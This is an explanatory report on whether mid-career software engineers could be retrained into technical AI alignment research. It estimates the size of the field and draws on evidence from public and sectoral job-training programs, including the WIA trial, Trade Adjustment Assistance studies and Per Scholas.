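# Can Mid-Career Retraining Scale the Technical Alignment Workforce?

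## What would it mean to scale the alignment workforce through retraining?

Technical alignment research is research and engineering meant to make AI systems act as intended and to detect when they do not. Safety researchers do this work at AI companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes. The field is young and small, and its employers report a particular shortage of senior people. Software engineering is a far larger profession, and many mid-career engineers (those with roughly five or more years of professional experience) already have some of the skills alignment research requires.

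Retraining is organized learning that moves a person into a different occupation, rather than improving their work in their current one. Governments, charities and companies have retrained workers for decades, and economists have measured the results in many occupations. There appears to be no controlled trial of retraining into alignment research, so any estimate of what it could achieve has to rely on evidence from those other occupations.

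### What safety researchers do

Alignment research includes empirical work, which involves running experiments on current AI systems, and theoretical work, which involves reasoning mathematically about future ones. According to *AI safety technical research*, a guide from the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours, theoretical work offers fewer jobs, while empirical work involves a lot of programming. Most engineers who retrain would therefore do empirical work. Three tasks illustrate what this work is like.

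Interpretability is the study of why a model produces the outputs it does. A neural network turns its input into long lists of numbers, layer by layer. A researcher records these numbers and looks for patterns that match something a person can name, then often alters a pattern to see whether the model's behavior changes. Examples include a study of how AlphaZero, a game-playing program, learned chess, and a search for knowledge inside language models.

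Other researchers test models for dangerous behavior. An engineer might build a sealed-off computer environment, give the model a task and tools inside it, run the model many times and score what it did. Researchers use some of these tests to find out whether a model can do harm, as the nonprofit METR did with OpenAI's GPT-4, and others to find out whether it would do harm in practice.

A third task is to improve how models learn from human feedback. In the basic method, people compare a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the ones they prefer. This fails when people cannot tell a good answer from a bad one, for instance when the answer is a very long computer program. One proposed remedy is debate, where two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person judges. Engineers build the training runs and measure whether debate helps judges reach the right answer more often.

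### How many people do it

Estimates of the alignment workforce range from several hundred to several thousand people, mainly because people define the field differently. An early estimate in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI* (Hilton, 2023) was about 400 full-time equivalents, where two half-time workers count as one. It covered all work on reducing existential risk from AI, meaning the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster. 80,000 Hours put the technical part at around 300 people in 2022.

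The most detailed recent count, from September 2025, is about 600 full-time equivalents in technical AI safety work and 500 in policy, governance and advocacy. Its compiler listed every AI safety organization they could find and estimated each one's staff from its website. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) cites the total of 1,100 and calls it a likely undercount, because it includes only organizations that describe their own work as AI safety. Qureshi estimates that a few thousand people work on the most important risks from advanced AI, counting both technical and non-technical work. In an undated comment, Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gives a similar estimate of thousands rather than tens of thousands for misalignment alone. Both estimates are informed guesses, with no list that others could check.

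Published papers support the view that many people work outside the labeled organizations. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* reports on a project that used a language model to classify every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences since 2019. It lists 999 safety papers at the two conferences held so far in 2026, or 8.3% of all accepted papers. Of the 954 whose full text the project could retrieve, only 150 had a verified tie to a safety organization or funder on its list. But papers are a poor measure of careers, because a doctoral student with one paper on adversarial attacks may never write another, and much alignment work appears only in reports and blog posts.

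Broader definitions give much larger numbers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) maps 4,564 authors with more than one paper, about a fifth of all the authors in its data, but it combines safety with AI ethics. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from Georgetown University's ETO research-data project, reports about 45,000 safety-related articles for 2018 to 2023 under a deliberately wide definition. The conference classification has 215 safety papers for 2019 to 2023. The counts differ partly because the projects cover different venues and partly because they define safety differently.

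The same problem affects counts inside companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a digest of Olson's March column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* (2026), about 373 of more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI focus on AI safety. The digest doesn't define a safety role. The September 2025 count found only 85 technical safety staff at the first three companies combined. Hiring is unlikely to explain a fourfold difference in six months. The larger figure probably includes staff who work on policy or on abuse of the companies' products.

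The narrow count of about 600 is the most useful base for judging retraining because it covers only technical work and comes with a list of employers. It also includes a growth rate of 21% a year. At that rate, the field would gain roughly 130 people net in the following year and total a little under 800 by the end of 2026. A program that added 100 safety researchers a year would be large relative to that base, but it would matter much less if the true number is several thousand.

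### Kinds of work an engineer might enter

Those totals combine jobs that require quite different things from a newcomer. MATS Research runs a fellowship, a paid, fixed-term placement in which newcomers do alignment research under a mentor. In late 2025 it held 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. It describes three types of researcher. An Iterator quickly runs experiments on an existing agenda. A Connector creates a new agenda, sometimes a whole new approach to the problem. An Amplifier advances other people's research by managing projects across organizations, supporting researchers and turning technical results into action.

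Building safety measures into production systems is a separate job at the leading AI companies. If researchers find a way to make a model refuse more harmful requests, an engineer then has to put it into a product without making the model worse at following instructions, writing code or getting facts right. Machine-learning engineers on Anthropic's Safeguards team do this kind of work, and *Three AI Labs, 708 Open Roles, And a Glimpse of the Future*, a newsletter's survey of job advertisements, lists openings for them.

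An experienced engineer's skills carry over most directly to this production work. But the companies fill these jobs largely from their existing engineering staff, who already know the systems. The shortest route may therefore be to move from a company's product team to its safety team, without a fellowship or other outside retraining program.

Iterator work is the next closest. 80,000 Hours says strong software engineers could apply for contributor roles in empirical research immediately, even without a machine-learning background. Its guide quotes a rough test from Google DeepMind's safety team, which is whether the applicant can reproduce a typical machine-learning paper in a few hundred hours. Research leads, who propose projects and set direction, need less programming skill and more research taste, meaning the ability to choose promising questions, scope them and drop them in time.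 The vast majority have a PhD.

Employers currently want Iterators most. But a majority of the technical organizations that MATS Research interviewed expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over the routine running of experiments. If they are right, the easiest research job for engineers to retrain for is also the most exposed to automation. Experience offers some protection. Interviewees said senior engineers notice bad design in AI-written code that junior engineers often accept. These are impressions from a small group that MATS Research picked from its own knowledge of the field, and nobody has formally checked how well the forecasts in its 2024 edition held up. The interviews do show what employers believed when they planned their 2026 hiring.

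### Four quantities behind "scaling"

To scale the workforce through retraining means to add productive safety researchers faster than the field would otherwise gain them. How many it adds by a given date depends on four quantities:

- *N*, the number of people who start retraining each year;
- *s*, the share who succeed, meaning that they go on to do useful alignment work that they would not have done without the program;
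- *T*, the time to productivity, which runs from the start of retraining until a person's work is worth more than the supervision it uses;
- *A*, the absorptive capacity, or the number of newcomers a year whom the field can supervise, employ and put to useful work.

If all four stay constant, the number of added researchers after *H* years is roughly

min(*N* × *s*, *A*) × (*H* − *T*)

for any *H* longer than *T*. Take invented figures: 1,000 engineers start each year, 20% succeed, they need two years, and the field can take in 150 a year. Multiplying starters by the success rate over four years suggests 800 new researchers. The formula gives 150 × 2, or 300. Doubling the number of starters would add nobody, because capacity is already the limit, whereas cutting the training time by a year would add 150 people.

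In practice, these quantities also affect one another. A program that admits more people may have to accept weaker applicants, which lowers *s*. Newcomers who later become supervisors raise *A*, while those who need close supervision for a long time use it up.

### Why a placement rate is not a treatment effect

Training programs usually publish a placement rate, the share of participants who later hold a job in the field. This rate can be very different from *s*, which is a treatment effect, the difference between a person's outcome with the program and what it would have been without it.

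A hypothetical fellowship admits 100 excellent engineers, and 70 of them work in alignment a year later, a placement rate of 70%. If 55 would have found such jobs anyway by applying directly, the fellowship added 15 people, a treatment effect of 15 percentage points. A second hypothetical program admits 100 engineers with few contacts in the field and places 30, of whom only 5 would have found such jobs without it. It added 25 people with less than half the placement rate. If both programs cost $40,000 per participant, the fellowship spends about $57,000 per person placed but about $267,000 per person added, compared with $160,000 per person added for the second program.

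Crediting the fellowship with the 70% ignores selection bias, which arises when people who enter a program would have done better or worse than others anyway. Competitive fellowships choose applicants who were already likely to succeed, so their results look too good. Public programs for the unemployed can also look too effective, because people often enroll just after losing a job, when their earnings are unusually low, and some of the later recovery would have happened without training. If a program instead takes people whose prospects are worse than average, comparing them with other workers will make the program look less useful than it is.

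Nobody can observe what an engineer who took the fellowship would have done without it. A randomized trial gets around this by assigning places by lottery. If 200 qualified engineers apply for 100 places, the winners and losers will be alike on average in talent, motivation and contacts, so a later difference between the groups is evidence of the program's effect. The comparison has to include everyone who won a place, even those who dropped out, because dropouts are not a random selection. If 70 winners and 55 losers succeeded, the 95% confidence interval for the effect would run from about 2 to 28 percentage points. With a single cohort of this size, evaluators could therefore distinguish an excellent alignment fellowship from a useless one, but could hardly tell whether its effect was modest or good.

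When admission wasn't decided by lottery, researchers look for a quasi-experiment, which is a rule, accident or cut-off that sorts people almost as a lottery would. Suppose a program admits everyone who scores 80 or more on an entrance test. Applicants with 79 and 81 points are nearly the same, so a jump in later employment at exactly 80 points probably comes from the program. The result applies to people near the cut-off and may not hold for the strongest applicants.

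Even a well-run lottery can overstate the gain to the field. If the number of jobs is fixed, winners may take positions that losers or other applicants would have filled. The trial would then show 15 added researchers while the field's headcount stayed the same, although the people hired might be better prepared.

The timing of a study can also distort its results. A good program looks harmful during the lock-in period, when trainees are still in training and earn or produce less than they otherwise would. 80,000 Hours gives a median pay of $222,000 for software engineers in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2020, so six months of full-time retraining would cost a typical engineer there about $111,000 in lost pay, before any stipend. A study that stops after a year may record most of that loss and little of the gain.

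### Borrowing evidence from other occupations

Most retraining studies follow low-paid workers or people who have lost their jobs. The engineers in question are well paid and employed, which changes what we can infer about them from these studies.

*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent*, a 2026 opinion piece, says that an established professional has to quit a job and take a large pay cut for the usual fellowship, a placement of about three months with no promise of work afterward. Someone out of work gives up little by entering a course, so enrollment rates from public programs are very weak evidence of how many engineers would start.

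Most studies also measure success by earnings. That suits a program meant to lift people out of low-paid work, but an engineer who becomes an excellent safety researcher may earn less, and one who returns to a better-paid product job would count as a success. An earnings gain of several thousand dollars among warehouse workers also can't be used to estimate how many safety researchers retraining would add. For alignment, the outcome that matters is useful research, which few retraining studies have had reason to measure.

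Engineers, however, start much closer to the new occupation than most trainees do. They can program, have worked on large systems, and in many cases have learned new technical fields on the job, so their success rate could be well above that of a public program. People disagree about how much closer they start. The same opinion piece suggests that mid-career professionals could learn the safety part reasonably well from about a week of reading and a weekend workshop. That suggestion is mainly about communications, operations and management roles, and one reader who replied was still skeptical. Research roles require more, since a week of reading is unlikely to give anyone research taste.

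Findings about how retraining programs work apply to engineers better than findings about how much participants earn. If careful screening or employer involvement raises success among several quite different groups of workers, it is reasonable to expect some benefit for engineers too. The lock-in period should also apply, and because engineers' salaries are so high, they will give up more pay during it than the workers in most of the studies did.

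## Do public retraining programs move experienced workers into new occupations?

Public retraining programs mainly serve people who have lost a job or earn little, and they typically pay for a vocational course lasting from a few months to two years. On average they raise employment and earnings somewhat, often only after two or three years. There is much less evidence that they move people into new occupations, because few evaluators measured whether participants changed occupation. In a national randomized trial in the United States, about half of participants did, whether or not the program offered them training.

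### A randomized trial of offering training

The main US program operated under the Workforce Investment Act (WIA) until a 2014 law, the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA), replaced it with a similar set of services. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* (2017) reports on the research firm's trial of the program for the US Department of Labor, known as the WIA Gold Standard evaluation. Between November 2011 and April 2013, Mathematica and its partners randomly assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 areas to one of three sets of services. The areas were also chosen at random, so the results describe the program nationally.

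Everyone in the trial could use basic services, such as a resource room at a job center. A counseling group could also get one-on-one help from staff. A training group could get the same help plus program money for a course. The program did not pay for anyone else's courses for 15 months. Mathematica followed participants through surveys for 30 months and through government wage records for 36 months.

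Offering training increased enrollment less than Mathematica had expected. Half of the training group took a course within 30 months, but so did 41% of the counseling group, who paid for it themselves or found other funding. If a course raised a trainee's earnings by $1,000 a quarter, this 9-point difference in enrollment would produce an average earnings gap of only about $90 between the groups, too little for the trial to detect. In the wage records, a gap of $683 in the first quarter was statistically significant, but a gap of $600 in the second was not.

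The table shows how much more or less the training group earned per quarter than the counseling group, in 2012 dollars. Only the first figure from the wage records is statistically significant.

| Quarter after the lottery | Survey | Wage records |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −589 | −683 |
| 2 | −896 | −600 |
| 4 | −434 | −128 |
| 6 | −186 | −177 |
| 8 | −129 | −65 |
| 10 | −191 | +105 |
| 12 | no data | +163 |

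A lock-in period would explain the early losses, since a typical trainee enrolled about three months after the lottery and finished about five months after enrolling. Earnings then caught up, and in the wage records the training group ended slightly ahead. The final $163 difference could be chance. If it were real and came entirely from the extra trainees, it would amount to about $1,800 a quarter for each of them. We therefore can't tell from the trial whether the courses did nothing or eventually helped a good deal, although Mathematica's best estimate is that after three years they had not made up for the earnings lost during training.

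Help from staff had clearer results. The counseling group received an average of 27 more minutes of one-on-one help than people limited to basic services and, according to the survey, earned about $7,100 more over 30 months, a gain of 20%. In the wage records, the gain was about $3,300 over 36 months, or 7%, which was not significant after adjusting for the trial's three comparisons. Even the smaller estimate is large for such a cheap service. Evaluations of alignment fellowships should therefore compare them with cheaper help, such as advice on where to apply, as well as with no help.

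### How often people changed occupation

Mathematica also compared each person's occupation before the lottery with their most recent one afterward. The occupation had changed for 50% of the training group, 49% of the counseling group and 47% of those limited to basic services. About 20% of each group worked in the same occupation as before, and the rest had no job in one of the two periods. Among people with a job in both periods, roughly seven in ten changed occupation, and the small differences between the groups could be due to chance. Unemployed people often take whatever work they can find, so a change of occupation does not by itself show that retraining worked.

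A better test is whether trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. Among those who took a course for a specific occupation, 41% of the training group and 38% of the counseling group found work in that occupation. About nine in ten trainees in both groups took vocational courses. Together, these figures imply that roughly 19% of everyone in the training group trained for an occupation and then entered it, compared with 14% of the counseling group. By this rough calculation, the offer of training added about five such people per hundred, some of whom might have entered the occupation without a course.

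*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (Jacobs and Canedy, 2026) analyzes more recent records from the same system, covering about 23 million periods of participation in WIOA programs from 2017 to 2023. Where the data were complete enough, 27% of participants returned to the same occupation and 45% to the same industry. Nearly three quarters therefore did not return to their old occupation, which is close to the share in the WIA trial, though Jacobs and Canedy take the return rates as evidence that the program rarely moves people into work that is harder to automate. Most of those who did not return moved to jobs about as routine as the ones they had left, and their gains came mainly from higher wages.

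Only about 5% of these participants received formal training. Afterward, 16% of the trainees drove heavy trucks, about 5% worked as registered nurses, and about 5% worked as practical nurses. These are real changes of occupation, and nursing is skilled work. But both fields have standard courses that lead to a license, and employers with many openings. Alignment research has far fewer openings and no license, so a newcomer has to persuade employers in other ways.

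Jacobs and Canedy do not attribute trainees' better results to the courses. People chose whether to train, and trainees had earned about half as much as other participants before the program. Some of their later gain was probably a recovery from an unusually bad period. The data also leave out people who had no job afterward, which makes the program look better than it was.

The way studies classify jobs may also hide engineers' moves into safety research. Mathematica used broad government categories, and the standard US system puts software developers and computer research scientists in the same one, so an engineer who became a safety researcher would probably not count as having changed occupation. A study of alignment training would need to look at what people work on.

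Most evaluators have not measured occupation. In *What Works?*, Card, Kluve and Weber (2015) reviewed 207 studies of training, job-search help and subsidized employment from many countries. The outcomes they list are employment, earnings, leaving the benefit system and unemployment. One exception in the wider literature, *Does Occupational Training by the Trade Adjustment Assistance Program Really Help Reemployment?* (Park, 2011), compared the occupation people trained for with the one they entered.

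### Gains that arrive late and may fade

The same review provides the best evidence on how effects change over time. Card and colleagues found that programs raised employment by an average of 1 to 3 percentage points in the first year after they ended, 3 to 5 points after one to two years, and 5 to 12 points after more than two. Job-search programs had similar effects early and late, while the effects of training grew.

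About half of the review's 857 estimates cover only the first year, and 16% go beyond two years, so most of the evidence comes from the period when training looks weakest. The long-run estimates are hard to compare with the short-run ones because they may come from different programs, and evaluators may have followed the more promising programs for longer. Results also varied widely between studies of similar precision, so the averages don't reliably predict how any single program will do. Randomized trials and other designs gave similar results on average, which is some reassurance about the non-randomized studies.

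Researchers can follow workers for much longer in Trade Adjustment Assistance, a US program for people who lose their jobs because of imports or offshoring. It pays for up to three years of training and extends unemployment benefits while people study. Laid-off workers, or someone acting for them, must petition the Department of Labor, and an investigator there decides whether trade caused the layoffs. Some investigators approve far more petitions than others. Supervisors assign cases mainly by who has time, so similar workers from the same industry can get different decisions by luck. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, used these chance differences as a quasi-experiment.

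Hyman measured each investigator's leniency by the share of their other cases they approved. Workers whose investigator had an approval rate 10 percentage points higher were about 6 percentage points more likely to be approved. Hyman then compared the earnings of workers from the same industry who were assigned to lenient and strict investigators, and scaled up the difference to estimate the effect of approval. The data covered about 300,000 workers, with earnings records from 24 states and Washington, D.C. Approval had no apparent effect on earnings before the layoffs, as one would expect if approval were a matter of luck.

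Approved workers gave up about $10,000 in income while training. Ten years later they had earned about $50,000 more in total than comparable workers who were not approved. Roughly two thirds of the gain came from spending more time in work and one third from higher pay. But the yearly advantage shrank and was gone by the tenth year. The 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* has the same main results.

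This program would have looked like a failure after two years, and after five its gains might have seemed likely to last. An earlier evaluation by Schochet and colleagues, which Hyman discusses, followed participants for four years and found little benefit. Many of its trainees had finished their courses during the Great Recession, while the comparison group had looked for work earlier.

The fading did not appear in states where people trained for longer. Hyman suggests that short courses taught skills that were in demand at the time but soon went out of date. States also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. What an engineer learns in a short course on current alignment methods could also go out of date, though their general engineering skills would keep their value.

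Hyman's estimate may be too high. It measures the effect of approval, and earlier research found that only 25% to 45% of approved workers used the benefits. If that range applied to this sample, the ten-year gain for each participant would be about $110,000 to $200,000. That seems like a lot for workers who had earned about $27,000 a year before their layoffs and mostly received vocational training, so either more of them took part than in the earlier research or the estimate is too high. The estimate also applies to borderline petitions, where the choice of investigator could affect the decision, and it combines the effect of training with that of extended unemployment benefits.

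Hyman estimates that workers in the program earned a return of nearly 50% a year on the income they gave up. The estimated return to society as a whole was between 0% and 9%, after also counting the costs of the courses, taxation and slower job searches.

Hyman had no usable data on occupations but did measure changes of industry. In areas with high unemployment, approval made workers 28 percentage points more likely to switch industry and 20 points more likely to move to a different local labor market. These figures don't show how many workers changed occupations, since an accountant who leaves a factory for a hospital changes industry but is still an accountant. Separate program records from 2001 to 2007 show that some aircraft workers trained for a new occupation, as medical assistants, while many workers who had made men's clothing trained to operate sewing machines.

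### Workers in occupations exposed to AI

*How Retrainable are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) examines whether retraining helps people whose jobs AI could partly do, based on training under WIA and WIOA from 2012 to 2024. In one revised version, the earnings gain from training for workers from highly exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 a quarter in 2022–2024. Another revised version, which describes a dataset of 1.9 million training spells, gives $900 and $2,900.

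In this study, exposure means the extent to which software could perform an occupation's tasks. The most common highly exposed workers in the sample were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. Training for "AI-intensive" work means training for an occupation with many tasks that software could perform, and has little to do with learning to build or study AI systems.

There was no lottery, so Hyman and colleagues matched each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. According to the August 2025 version of their paper, both people had to have left the program in the same year, come from the same broad occupational group and had a similar level of AI exposure. Among the remaining candidates, the researchers chose the person closest to the trainee in age, sex, education, location, receipt of benefits and several other characteristics. The treatment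 effect is the average difference in earnings within these pairs.

Trainees and their matches had similar earnings before the program, even though the researchers had not matched on earnings. This makes the comparison more credible, but the two groups could still have differed in motivation or plans for the future. The researchers argue that who gets trained is partly a matter of chance because caseworkers make the decision. But if caseworkers favor applicants who seem likely to succeed, those applicants' better results would look like an effect of training.

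The main analysis used far fewer than the full 1.9 million training spells. In the August 2025 version, it used about 108,000 of the 1.67 million spells then available, and only 22% of spells had complete occupation codes. It included only people with earnings in all three quarters before the program and all three after it. Hyman and colleagues report that including people with gaps in their earnings hardly changed the results. But the records do not cover the time people spent in the program, so the estimated gains leave out the lock-in period. A three-quarter follow-up is also too short to show whether the gains fade, as they did under Trade Adjustment Assistance.

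The August 2025 version put more weight on the smaller gains from training for AI-intensive occupations. Workers from highly exposed occupations gained an average of about $1,470 a quarter from training, while people who trained for AI-intensive occupations gained about $1,040, or 29% less. The revised summary omits this difference and emphasizes the rise in gains over time, which Hyman and colleagues attribute mainly to moves into less exposed occupations and, to a smaller extent, to more courses that teach skills useful alongside AI. Because people chose their own target occupations, the 29% difference is not good evidence that the same person would earn more by avoiding AI-intensive work.

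Of the main earnings studies covered here, this one ties the gains most directly to changes of occupation, but it does not estimate how many people changed occupation because of training. In the August 2025 version, few trainees stayed in exactly the same occupation, but in the WIA trial about half of the job seekers without an offer of training changed occupation too. Karen Ni, one of the researchers, warns in the Harvard Gazette's *AI took your job — can retraining help?* against generalizing from these trainees, who were mostly displaced workers with lower incomes.

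The estimated gains are also much larger than those the WIA trial detected for an earlier version of the same program. That trial had little statistical power to detect such gains, and it took place when unemployment was around 8%. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains in recent years, when employers were short of workers. They suggest that employers give more weight to a training certificate when they have to consider people they would normally pass over. Card and colleagues found the opposite across many countries, with larger effects for programs that ran during recessions. Until researchers assign WIOA training by lottery in a strong economy, some of the estimated $3,000 gain could still be selection bias.

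### Older and better-paid workers

Few of these studies isolate people in mid-career, and those that examine age give mixed results. Card and colleagues found smaller average effects for older workers, and Jacobs and Canedy found that good outcomes became less common with age. Older participants in Jacobs and Canedy's study were also more likely to be unemployed when they entered, which may explain part of the difference.

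Evidence from community colleges is more encouraging. *The Impact of Community College Retraining on Older Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 2005) examines people in Washington State who lost their jobs in the early 1990s. It uses many years of wage records to compare those who took college courses with those who did not. For workers aged 35 or over, a year of courses raised long-term earnings by about 8% for men and 10% for women, similar to the effect for younger workers, though older workers were less likely to enroll. The study was not a randomized trial, so its result depends on how well the wage histories account for differences between those who took courses and those who did not. The earnings gains also do not show how many students changed occupation.

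A person's previous occupation may matter more than their age. In the data that Jacobs and Canedy analyzed, previous occupation was the best predictor of whether someone's wages and type of work improved, partly because people who start in badly paid, routine jobs have more room to improve.

These effect sizes do not apply to engineers. About 77% of participants in the WIA trial had no education beyond high school, and Hyman excluded anyone who had earned $50,000 or more in a year before the petition, partly because such people seemed unlikely to train. Engineers would also give up far more pay while retraining than the roughly $10,000 that workers in Hyman's study lost.

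In the WIA trial, many job seekers in the comparison group found a course without program funding. This problem would probably be worse for a fellowship that retrains engineers, who have more savings, can read published research and run experiments on their own, and can apply directly to employers. Some of those the fellowship turned away would retrain anyway, which would make its effect smaller and harder to measure.

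## What do the successful job-training programs do differently?

Sectoral programs prepare people for jobs in a single industry. They screen applicants and plan the training with employers who are hiring. Some have raised earnings far more than the broad public programs have, mostly by moving people into better-paid work.

*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviews four randomized trials of such programs in the United States, with 6,465 participants. In the three trials with long follow-ups, people offered a place earned 12% to 34% more in the latest year available than people who lost the lottery. These comparisons include people who dropped out or never started.

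Year Up, which gives 18- to 24-year-olds six months of classes and then a six-month internship, had the largest earnings gain, 34% in the fifth year. Project QUEST in San Antonio supports people through one to three years of health-care courses at community colleges, and its participants were still earning 15% more in the eleventh year. WorkAdvance, a model that four organizations ran, produced the 12% gain in about the sixth year. The fourth trial, the Sectoral Employment Impact Study, covered three programs and found a 29% gain in the second year, when the trial ended.

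Most participants had low incomes and no college degree, and many were out of work. For experienced engineers, the programs' methods are therefore more relevant than the size of the gains.

### From application to job at Per Scholas

Per Scholas, a nonprofit that began in the Bronx, trains people for jobs in information technology. It took part in the Sectoral Employment Impact Study and WorkAdvance. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy that paid for the long-term follow-ups of WorkAdvance, describes how the program works in its *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025).

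Staff first screen for applicants who can finish the course and succeed in the industry, but who are not so qualified that they could easily find such a job on their own. In the first trial, applicants needed a high-school diploma or its equivalent and had to test at a tenth-grade level in English and math.

People admitted to Per Scholas take 15 weeks of technical training, which took 30 to 35 hours a week in the first trial. They work toward an industry certificate in repairing computers and troubleshooting networks. They also practice interviews, write résumés and get individual coaching. Local employers advise on the curriculum, so Per Scholas can change its courses when demand shifts.

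Staff then use their contacts with employers to find jobs for graduates. In the WorkAdvance version, staff kept coaching people after they started work, pointed them to the next job up and helped anyone laid off find another. Nearly four in five people offered a place completed the training. The program cost about $8,000 per participant in 2025 dollars.

The offer made a large difference to what people learned. According to Katz and colleagues' review, it raised the share with a relevant certificate from 8% to 54%. Across the four WorkAdvance providers, the share who got any education or training rose by 21 to 27 percentage points. In the national WIA trial the increase was 9 points, which is one reason an effect was so hard to detect there.

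### Results at the four WorkAdvance providers

The WorkAdvance trial enrolled 2,564 people between June 2011 and June 2013. All four providers used the same program components, but they worked in different industries, and only Per Scholas had long experience with this kind of program. MDRC, the research organization that ran the trial, reports results by provider in *Employment and Earnings Effects of the WorkAdvance Demonstration After Seven Years* (Kanengiser and Schaberg, 2022).

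The table combines their figures with those of Katz and colleagues, and compares people offered a place with the control group. The second column shows the difference, in percentage points, in the share working in the target sector after about two years. The other columns show the difference in annual earnings.

| Provider and sector | Working in sector | Earnings, years 2–3 | Earnings, year 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
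| Per Scholas (information technology) | +42 | +$4,877 (31%) | +$4,844 (14%) |
| Towards Employment (health care, manufacturing) | +18 | +$1,532 (12%) | +$886 (5%) |
| Madison Strategies (transportation, manufacturing) | +23 | +$870 (6%) | +$353 (2%) |
| St. Nicks Alliance (environmental cleanup) | +11 | −$90 (−1%) | +$2,534 (10%) |
| All four | +24 | +$1,965 (13%) | +$1,909 (8%) |

All four providers moved people into the target sector, but only Per Scholas raised average earnings by a statistically significant amount. CLEAR, the US Department of Labor's evidence-review service, notes that Per Scholas drove the combined result in year 7. Three providers, including Per Scholas, increased the share of people earning at least $40,000 that year, though the evidence for each increase is weak. The combined gain of 8% is smaller than the 12% in the 2021 review.

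The choice of occupation probably explains much of the difference between providers. Successful Per Scholas trainees most often became computer support specialists, an occupation that paid about $49,000 a year on average. At Towards Employment, the most common job was personal care aide, which paid about $13,000. St. Nicks Alliance moved people into pest control and hazardous-material removal, where average pay was barely higher than in the jobs they would otherwise have found.

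Arnold Ventures reports that Per Scholas trainees earned about $42,000 more than the control group over ten years, a gain of 16%. The yearly gain was 15% in year 8, then 6% in year 9 and 5% in year 10, and the last two figures could be due to chance. The measured gain shrank because the control group's earnings rose faster, from about $35,600 in year 8 to $42,800 in year 10, not because trainees' earnings fell. This is what we would expect if the program gave trainees a head start and the control group eventually caught up. But estimates also become less precise as people's earnings spread out, so the narrowing may not be real.

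### Better jobs or more jobs?

A program can raise average earnings by getting more people into work or by getting them into work that pays better. Engineers already have jobs, so they can benefit only from the second.

Katz and colleagues tested this with the WorkAdvance data. In years 2 and 3, average earnings rose by 13%, while the number of quarters with any earnings rose by only 5%. If those extra quarters paid what the control group earned in a typical quarter, they would account for a little over a third of the gain. By the fifth and sixth years, the effect on employment had disappeared, but participants still earned more than the control group.

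The rest of the gain must come from participants earning more while employed, through higher wages or longer hours. Kanengiser and Schaberg report that hourly wages accounted for around half or more of the second-year gain at each provider.

Katz and colleagues checked whether people had entered better-paid occupations by classifying the job each person described in a survey and looking up average US pay for that occupation. The offer of a place raised this average by about $4,800, or 19%. The increase was 45% at Per Scholas and 1% at St. Nicks Alliance.

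The researchers do not give an exact share of the gain that came from changing occupation, but a rough estimate is possible. In the control group, each extra dollar in an occupation's average pay was associated with only 23 cents more in a person's own earnings. If the same was true of trainees, moving to better-paid occupations would explain about $1,100 of the second-year gain, or roughly two fifths. The true share could be higher, because mistakes in classifying jobs weaken the measured relationship. The estimate also overlaps with the employment effect, because the researchers set occupational pay to zero for people who had not worked at all.

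Trainees probably also found better positions within the target sector. If entering the sector explained the entire gain, each move would have had to raise earnings by about $10,500 a year, but control-group members in the sector earned only about $5,000 more than those outside it.

The result most relevant to alignment is that Per Scholas raised the share of people working in information technology from 18% to 60%. This 42-point treatment effect shows that a short program can greatly increase entry into a field. But support technicians need a few months of training and a standard certificate, and many employers hire them. An alignment program would have to prepare people for less standardized work at a much smaller number of employers.

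### Did the training or the job placement help?

Sectoral programs combine several services, and WorkAdvance did not randomize them separately. But two providers, Madison Strategies and Towards Employment, changed their approach partway through. At first they tried to place about half of their participants in jobs before any occupational training, hoping these participants would learn at work. Staff found that they ended up in low-wage jobs without the skills to advance, and from late 2012 both providers trained almost everyone first.

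Early results seemed to support the change. At Madison Strategies, the annual effect in years 2 and 3 went from a loss of $923 for early participants to a gain of $2,633 for later ones. At Towards Employment, it rose from $625 to $2,142. Katz and colleagues treat this as only suggestive evidence that training matters, because neither difference was clearly significant and both providers were also gaining experience. Per Scholas had always trained people first, and its effect fell by half between early and later participants, which gives an idea of how much these numbers vary by chance.

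The seven-year results weaken the case further. Kanengiser and Schaberg found no significant difference between early and later participants at any provider, and no significant earnings gain for the later participants. So we can't tell from WorkAdvance whether the courses helped more than the coaching and contacts. A fellowship for engineers combines the same elements, and part of its benefit may come from a mentor who introduces newcomers to employers and vouches for them. Evaluators could test that by offering some applicants only the introductions.

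Katz and colleagues also consider why employers leave this training to charities. A company that teaches a widely useful skill may lose the worker to a competitor, so companies teach less of it than the industry as a whole would want. If programs fill that gap, their gains should last, but if they help people into a temporary shortage, the gains should fade as others train for the same jobs. The researchers favored the first explanation because the gains had persisted. Per Scholas's smaller gains in years 9 and 10 are some evidence against that explanation, while Project QUEST's results still support it.

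### What screening does to the result

*Meeting the Needs of Workers and Employers* (Tessler, Bangser and colleagues, 2014) reports that, on average, only one in five WorkAdvance applicants was eligible and qualified. Employers' requirements largely determined the criteria. Depending on the provider, applicants might have to pass a drug test or show reading and math skills at a sixth- to tenth-grade level. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which probably discouraged less motivated people.

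The lottery took place after this screening, so both groups had passed it, and the programs' choice of strong applicants cannot account for the difference between them. But the trial doesn't show how much training would help the four in five applicants who never reached the lottery. They might gain less because they could not keep up with the course or employers would still not hire them. Applicants whom providers considered overqualified might also gain little, since they could get similar jobs without help.

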